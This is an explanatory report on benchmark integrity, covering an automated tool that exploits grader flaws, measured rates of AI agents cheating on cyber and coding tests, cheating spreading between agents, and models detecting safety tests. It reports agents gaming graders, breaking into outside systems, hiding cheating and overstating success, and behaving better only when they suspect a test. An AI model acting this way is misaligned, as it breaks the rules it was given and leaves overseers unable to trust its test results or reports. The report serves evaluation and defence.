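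BenchJack directs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, noting every grader input that the tested system can influence. It then checks the code for each class of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and keeps improving it, aiming for the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, covering programming, websites, desktop computing and other work.

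| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can affect the grading | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material from the agent as a program | NetArena, AgentBench |
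| Prompt injection | An AI judge may obey instructions inside the answer it is judging | None |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for certain words without checking that the answer is right | WebArena |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader gives credit for something easier than the task | MLE-bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have changed | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
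| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | None |

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks and near-perfect scores on nine, without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. The exploit worked on every task in one part of AgentBench, but its overall success rate stayed below 90%.

BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, but the total is a poor measure of how vulnerable the benchmarks were, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a flaw in one of them can add at most 0.2 percentage points to a score, while a flaw shared by all of them can add up to 100. Isolation failures were relatively few, but they tended to expose every task in a benchmark.

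Wang and colleagues allowed only exploits that used the benchmark's official procedure and relied on information and actions available to a model during the test. But BenchJack could study the benchmark's code beforehand and had instructions to look for exploits. Its scores show what a fully informed optimiser could achieve, but they don't measure how often models cheat.

They also had a second coding agent repair each benchmark using BenchJack's findings. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack audited the repaired benchmarks, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. An evaluator who only reran the old exploits would have thought nearly all the benchmarks were safe.

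Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of repair on the four benchmarks that had improved most, auditing them again after each round. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Benchmarks that stayed secure after repairs kept the agent well apart from the grader, scored by fixed rules, and read the agent's output in a strict format. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in the same process needed a new design, because small repairs couldn't separate the two.

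A result of zero means BenchJack found nothing more to exploit. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so a flaw it tends to overlook could have survived all three rounds.

### How often models cheat without being asked

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which gives figures on cheating by models that had not been told to cheat. In the tests it covers, a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke those rules or went outside the task to take a shortcut, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the record of each run.

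Each of the five models tried to cheat in some of its 475 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each rate could differ by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so the order of the three GPT models means little. AISI regards the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. It saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and suspects that how developers train a model matters more.

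In one case, AISI accidentally set a task that nobody could solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to look for answers. The independent evaluator METR (2026) later investigated the incident.

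Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. When AISI asked, the models didn't consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Rogero, found that when developers penalise signs of cheating in the written reasoning, models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

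*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, tested each of 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public collection of hacking-contest problems, and let them search the web. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked the record of every run for cheating, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, 26.1% honestly and 15.4% by cheating. They tried to cheat on 33.0% of the tasks, and a little over half of those attempts failed. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that didn't cheat, and it passed no tasks.

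Some of this is cheating only in a loose sense, because the models had a search tool and no rule against looking up solutions. Of the 167 tasks with cheating, 161 involved a web search. The 33.0% is therefore good evidence of how often agents take an available shortcut, but weaker evidence of how often they knowingly break a rule.

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting honest passes separately. This is better than counting every pass, but it can badly underestimate a model that looks up answers it could have worked out. The table compares four of the models, with and without an ordinary instruction not to cheat.

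| Model | All passes, no warning | Honest passes, no warning | Honest passes, ordinary warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 of the 23 tasks honestly, far fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. With a warning, it solved 20 honestly and came out well ahead. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues advise ignoring differences of four tasks or fewer, but Opus 4.8's increase of 12 is well above that threshold.

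Published rates of cheating depend heavily on what researchers count. CAISI built a tool to search its old test records for cheating and found it in about 0.3% of its Cybench records. Another audit found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts, included more kinds of behaviour, and used a condition with no warning.

Rates also depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on 30% of the Cybench tasks with no warning and on 4% with the strictest warning. On an early version of MirrorCode, another benchmark, METR found that it tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Rogero cites evidence that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions, so a cheating rate describes a model on a particular test. Cheating also happens outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of real coding work and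 judged nearly 2% to contain severe cases of agents overstating their success or evading review.

### Telling models not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues tried two warnings. In the ordinary one, they told models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. In the severe one, they listed the forbidden actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

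| | No warning | Ordinary warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Honest passes | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Tasks with cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Tasks with cheating by probing the test system | 15 | 29 | 20 |

Warnings took almost no effort to add and worked well on average. Honest passes rose, probably because models that would have looked up the answer now had to attempt the task. However, eight of the 22 models still passed at least once by cheating under the severe warning.

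The warnings reduced web searches much more than they reduced attempts to find the answer in the test system itself. Seven models that hadn't probed the system before did so under the severe warning. There were only 20 such cases among 506 runs, so this may partly be chance, but it suggests that some models switched to another shortcut. In seven cases under the severe warning, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

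In other experiments, the effect of warnings varied widely. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems that no honest program can pass, stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. But in a 2025 test by METR that Rogero describes, a model cheated in 80% of runs with no warning and in 80% when told not to cheat. When asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, it cheated in 95%. The wording and the model both seem to matter, so an evaluator can't assume that a warning that worked once will work again.

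A warning can name only the loopholes its writer has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains planted loopholes, and a program can detect when an agent uses one. Evaluators can therefore warn agents about some of the loopholes and test whether they also avoid the rest, without relying on an AI judge to recognise cheating.

Developers can also give the opposite instruction during training, telling the model that reward hacking is acceptable for the current exercise. This is called "inoculation prompting". If the model then exploits the grader, it is following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobedience. In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research, and inoculation prompting reduced this effect. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why the technique works and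 that later research has found gaps in it.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

When agents work in teams, one agent's discovery can quickly spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where one of the visible tests for each problem expects a wrong answer, so a correct program fails it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their programs to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

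When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' programs and see whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Teammates' examples accounted for only part of the increase, since a third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests. The sentence told the agents how the measure worked, but it didn't suggest a trick or lift the ban on cheating. When agents working alone received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

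An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record shows the effect of an example more clearly. When the record contained no accepted cheats, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and when it contained one, 96% did. The share rose from 9% to 86% among gpt-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% among gpt-5.6-terra agents.

Marking a cheat as rejected only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance of a cheat as permission, and agents often gave acceptance as their reason for copying. Vaid's other explanation is that a cheat, whatever its label, shows an agent how to pass a test that every honest program fails. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% after the addition of a line saying that an audit had reversed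 the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Permission seems to explain part of the copying, and the demonstration much of the rest.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

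Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends on the task as well as on the neighbours.

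Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate's chat message pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the record showed the same cheat as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result may not hold for other tasks. Vaid's experiments also used only programming problems with no honest way to pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

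Cheating can spread among AI agents even when researchers haven't planted it. Google DeepMind researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, though nobody had asked them to.

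### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 several news sites reported a large drop in cheating by AI models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported the news under a headline that called the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models "far less likely to cheat". The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

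| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), whose Ukrainian title means that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat far less than their competitors. This description fits the results better than a claim about new models in general. Gray Swan's report on Gemini 4 Neon is dated one day after its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Neon cheated ten times as often. The benchmark shows a wide gap between developers, but showing that models are improving would require comparing each developer's older and newer models of the same kind.

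The low rates also can't be compared with AISI's 8 to 14%. Neither AISI nor the 22-model study tested any of the models in the table, and the tasks were different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That was at least careless, but it is a different failure from searching the web for a hidden flag. Gray Swan's overall rate for a model includes both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary, so it doesn't show how often the model does either.

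Some independent evidence supports the good results. Claude Opus 5.5 also behaved well in Vaid's experiments, and an earlier benchmark of agents without internet access found no exploits by the newest Claude models of the time. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers probably didn't train on them. But a developer could still train on similar scenarios, and a model could still behave better because it detects the test.

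## When the model recognises the test, 2025–2026

Even if a developer keeps its test items secret, as Gray Swan does, a model can recognise a test from clues within it, such as a password left in an oddly convenient place or a tool that returns inconsistent data. The model can thus learn something about the evaluation that was neither published nor revealed by earlier scores. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the laboratory procedure, but a language model can pick up such clues without being designed to.

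Discussions of evaluation awareness often conflate three claims: that a model can recognise a test, that it mentions this, and that it behaves differently as a result. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

To measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, researchers have to show it both, because a model that called every conversation a test would identify every test without being able to tell the difference. They can check whether it says it is being tested by reading its answers and written reasoning, but this misses whatever the model notices without mentioning. To measure whether awareness changes its behaviour, they have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Comparing runs in which it mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't isn't enough, because the scenarios that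 prompt the remark may also be more or less tempting than the others.

### Tests mixed with real conversations

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from benchmarks and which came from real use. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. People and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

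A model with a score of 0.83 still makes many mistakes. Suppose its level of suspicion follows one bell curve for tests and another of the same width for real use. If it mistakes a tenth of real conversations for tests, it will catch about 53% of the tests, while a model that matches the human score will catch about 76%. Needham and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that answers correctly when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

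In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, published results for Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the lab used a popular Anthropic test that puts models in fictional scenarios where something threatens their goals or continued operation. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives evaluation awareness scores of 60% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu AI's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chinese models had scored close to zero only a few months earlier. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

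These percentages have risen strikingly, but they come from one well-known test with dramatic plots. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional, and many human readers would have thought so too. Without a matching figure for real conversations, we can't tell how much of a 60% score reflects an ability to distinguish tests from real use and how much reflects a general habit of suspecting tests.

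OpenAI has described the same trend in its own models. Its statement of 3 December 2026, *How we measure alignment*, discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether test results hold outside the test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, OpenAI says that newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers they predict evaluators want, which ordinary users might never see.

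Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator examines each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

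Mythos 5.2 may have recognised more than 43% of the tests, since a model can recognise a test without basing any choice on it. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figure could be 43% whether the model used its awareness to behave better or worse.

### The answers to BrowseComp

Claude Opus 4.6 could find some of the answers to BrowseComp, a web-search test, without working out which test it was taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that these answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model can come across them during an honest search.

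According to a published summary of Anthropic's account, a team of agents attempted 1,266 problems, and 11 of the answers came from benchmark material. Most of these were ordinary leaks, but in two cases the model had identified the test and obtained the protected answer key.

The effect on the score was tiny. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the team of agents still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Failing all 11 would have lowered the score by less than a percentage point. Anthropic found three more cases in the single-agent results and marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

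The two cases are better evidence of what models can do than of how well Opus 4.6 searches. Hiding the answers had been enough to stop a model that stumbled on them, but not one that knew what to look for. The 16 failed attempts suggest that the protection still worked most of the time in early 2026. It may work less well against later models, because improvements in reasoning, programming and searching help a model find the answer key as well as do better at BrowseComp.

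### Changing what the model believes

Opus 4.6 acted on its belief that it was in a test, but altering the belief gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Anthropic did this inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Researchers identified patterns of internal activity, called features, that had become much more prominent during alignment training. Many related to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

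The speaker says this is what we would expect if awareness of being tested had been holding misbehaviour back. That is probably part of the explanation, but a feature for suspicious content may also help a model spot a real fraud or a harmful request. Suppressing that feature could make behaviour worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

*AutoHoney*, a paper from Google DeepMind, found a similar tendency in more realistic settings. The researchers planted opportunities for sabotage, known as honeypots, in four codebases in real use. They also gave the models conflicting goals, some as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils. Recognising the test usually suppressed scheming, but some models took the opportunity anyway. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the results provide little evidence of how often models scheme of their own accord.

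Anyone can run a simpler experiment by telling the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the start of the instructions for one honeypot: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

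The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Such runs are expensive, so the experiment used only one added line, the most telling of several changes from an earlier study. The single honeypot was very obvious and quite unlike ordinary work. The post's title originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment because they were no longer sure it was true.

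Two other observations make the result more worrying than a single honeypot would. On an unfinished benchmark from peralice's group, Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the graders had raised false alarms. In fact, the numbers in Fable's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

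peralice then tried an ordinary programming task whose grader had known weaknesses, and raised the target so that it was hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 exploited the weaknesses. peralice's provisional conclusion is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on traps that it can distinguish from ordinary work. If so, a benchmark made only of honeypots would show a threefold improvement that users might never notice.

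### What the tests report

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any model. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 34% of runs when it is unaware of a test and in 7% when it is aware, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The tests then report

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%.

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in real use is still 34%, nearly three times as high.

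| Share of tests recognised | Rate the tests report | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.6% | 34% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 34% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 34% |
| 95% | 8.4% | 34% |

A developer whose models moved from the first row to the third could truthfully report that cheating in its tests had more than halved, though users would see no change.

An evaluator who knew both the 7% and the 80% could work backwards to the 34%, but a small error in the 80% would change her estimate a lot. She would put the real rate at 25% if she believed the model recognised 70% of tests, and at 61% if she believed it recognised 90%.

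She might instead throw out every run in which the model mentioned a test. Suppose it mentions half of the tests it recognises. Out of 100 runs, she discards 40 and keeps 60, but in 40 of the 60 she keeps, the model recognised the test without mentioning it. The rate in the remaining runs is 16%, still less than half the true rate.

The 34% that peralice measured could understate how often Fable 5.2 takes shortcuts when it doesn't suspect a test. Nobody told the model about a test in those runs, but it may have guessed in some of them. If it guessed in half and took shortcuts in only 7% of that half, it must have taken them in 61% of the other half to reach 34% overall. The 61% would be slightly above the 57% for Fable 5.1. On that assumption, the whole difference between the two models in the runs without the added line would come from Fable 5.2's better guessing, not greater honesty. Checking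 the model's internal activity in those runs could help settle this.

### Knowing what the test is for

The calculation assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test, but two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable decisions in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* covers long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

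This comparison has the same weakness as the one between old and new ImageNet photographs, because the tests may have contained harder decisions. Hsu and Arnesen's second experiment avoids the problem by changing only what the model is told. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

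Peralice's added line both announces a benchmark and states that it measures behaviour, which is a strong hint not to cheat. Testing another version that announces a benchmark measuring speed would help show whether Fable 5.2 was responding to the announcement or to the stated purpose. If it was responding mainly to the purpose, the result would fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears to.

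In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that it was "being evaluated" on its ability to play chess. In all 20 games, the model used a chess program that was available on the computer, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it played five games without the program and lost.

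Five games are few, but a change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is very unlikely to be chance. The model knew it was being tested in both versions, though it had different information about what the test measured. Misunderstanding therefore seems a better explanation of the engine use than a settled wish to cheat. The model never disclosed the engine's help in its final answers, which is some evidence of cheating, but a player who believes help is allowed may also see no need to mention it.

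Awareness can be harmless in other ways too. Recognising an artificial situation is part of understanding the world, and a model that couldn't do it might also fail to recognise a scam. A model that believes the victims in a scenario are fictional may behave worse than it would with real people, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to point out a suspected test but asks it to behave "as if the consequences may be real". If a model did this reliably, its test results would be valid even when it recognised the test, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance.

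Evaluators have to account for awareness under any of these possibilities. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The experiments with Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.2 suggest that it can make a model look safer, while Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model can also look worse if it misjudges the test's purpose. Evaluators therefore can't correct a score until they know whether awareness raised or lowered it.

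### The limits of realistic tests

Making tests look more like real use helps, for instance by giving the model tools and data that are consistent with each other. But on the table's figures, if better scenarios reduced the share of tests recognised from 80% to 50%, the reported rate would rise only from 12.4% to 20.5%, still well below 34%.

Some test scenarios look suspicious however carefully evaluators build them. For example, a safety evaluator may want to know whether a model would disable its own monitoring if it had an easy opportunity. Such opportunities are rare in ordinary work, so finding one is a clue that the situation is a test. A more commonplace scenario would be more believable, but it wouldn't show whether the model would take that opportunity.

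Realism is also hard to measure. Suppose an evaluator rewrites her scenarios until the model stops mentioning tests. She may have removed the clues, or she may only have selected scenarios in which the model notices them without saying so. Because she used the number of remarks as a target, it would no longer be a reliable measure of realism.

The researcher Igor Ivanov argues that constant suspicion is tolerable if a model can't distinguish tests from real use. If the model in the illustration also suspected a test in 80% of real tasks, it would take shortcuts in 12.4% of both tests and real tasks, so the tests would accurately measure its behaviour in real use. Equal suspicion is easier to achieve than convincing a model that every test is real, but the tests stay accurate only while the suspicion lasts. If the model later found good evidence that a situation was real, such as a long history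 with the same user, its rate of shortcuts would rise towards 34%.

Evidence from real use avoids most of these problems because the model is not being tested. But conversations with users are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't access them. So the developers of the models being evaluated often hold the most informative evidence.

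## Building benchmarks for informed optimisers: what is done by late 2026

Outside evaluators can rarely read models' conversations with users, so they still depend on benchmarks. The more careful evaluators now assume that developers will study every test they publish. They defend against this by withholding information, such as the questions, or by disclosing how the test works and trying to make that knowledge less useful.

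### Private questions and the FrontierMath dispute

Keeping questions and answers private stops developers from training on them and agents from looking them up, but developers can still train their models on similar tasks. Good questions are also expensive to write, and the companies that can best afford them are often the ones whose models will be tested.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had all the questions and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission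 to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known any of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But a developer who has the answers can also use them to score every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. Kaggle contestants use the public leaderboard the same way, but with a limit on submissions.

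The holdout set should show whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath inflated its scores. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the benchmark had 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 harder ones in Tier 4. OpenAI had all the questions in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, it had the questions and solutions for 28 problems and neither for the other 20. The figures for the older model GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

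| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant and saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. That reading is fair, but the check is weak because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems. The difference there has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points, so it would need to exceed about 15 points to be statistically significant. If access had raised OpenAI's score by 10 points, this comparison would probably have missed it.

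The Tier 4 results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, though access to the other problems is very unlikely to have lowered their scores on those. Either luck played a part or the held-out problems were easier, and an easier holdout set can hide inflation in the scores on the other problems. Testing rival companies' models could help settle this, because those companies had access to neither set. If their models scored 40 points higher on the held-out problems and OpenAI's model scored only 30 points higher, access would seem to have raised OpenAI's score on the other problems by about 10 points.

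Privacy also meant that few outsiders could look for mistakes. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. It has published 12 problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

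### Questions without an answer key

Evaluators don't need to hide the answers if nobody knows them yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Every model gets a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

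The questions and the scoring rule can be public, since the only way to benefit from knowing them is to do the mathematics. But this protection weakens as people and AI systems publish solutions. Within months, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the test, as solved. At the end of October 2026, none of the models it had evaluated had training data recent enough to include a solution, but later models will.

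This approach works only where a program can check an answer that nobody has seen before. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* requires this of problems in another collection of open problems. The checking program must also be sound, or agents may find a flaw in it, as Google DeepMind's agents did. A test this hard also provides little information about most models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in that other collection, and a benchmark can't rank models if nearly all of them score zero.

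### Replacing the questions

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add or replace questions. LiveCodeBench also records when each programming problem appeared, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training data ended. The model cannot have memorised the answers to these problems in training, and the problems don't have to stay secret for long.

Exposure to old questions seems to affect models' results. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32 to 62.5% on two older programming tests between models' results on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of the gap may exist because common problems are easier, but probably not all of it.

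Even when a benchmark's questions are new, an agent that can search the web during the test may find the answers in older work. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

Evaluators who change the questions also make it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose model A scores 60% on January's questions and model B scores 66% on July's. B may be the better model, or July's questions may be easier. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, a small change in how they selected photographs moved accuracy by 14 points. The evaluator can retest A on July's questions, and if it scores 68%, B is the weaker model. But retesting costs money, and A's developer may have withdrawn the model by July.

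A method that takes less work is to reuse some of January's questions in July. Suppose A scored 60% on these questions in January and B would score 58% in July if it had never seen them, so the evaluator would correctly rank A higher. But if the questions were public, B may have trained on them, and memorised answers could raise its score to 65%, making it appear better than A. The reused questions are therefore reliable only if the evaluator keeps them private, so even a benchmark that publishes most of its questions needs some private ones to compare scores over time.

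### Several measures at once

David Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) discusses defences like these for organisations in general. His suggestions include keeping measures secret, using several different ones, choosing among them at random, and deciding exactly what to measure only after people have done the work. For the last of these, an employer could tell staff that a review will cover their year's work, then choose which projects to examine once the year is over. This prevents staff from concentrating on the chosen projects, but it also leaves them unsure what the employer wants. Manheim treats each defence as a trade-off, and he also advises designing measures that are closer to the goal.

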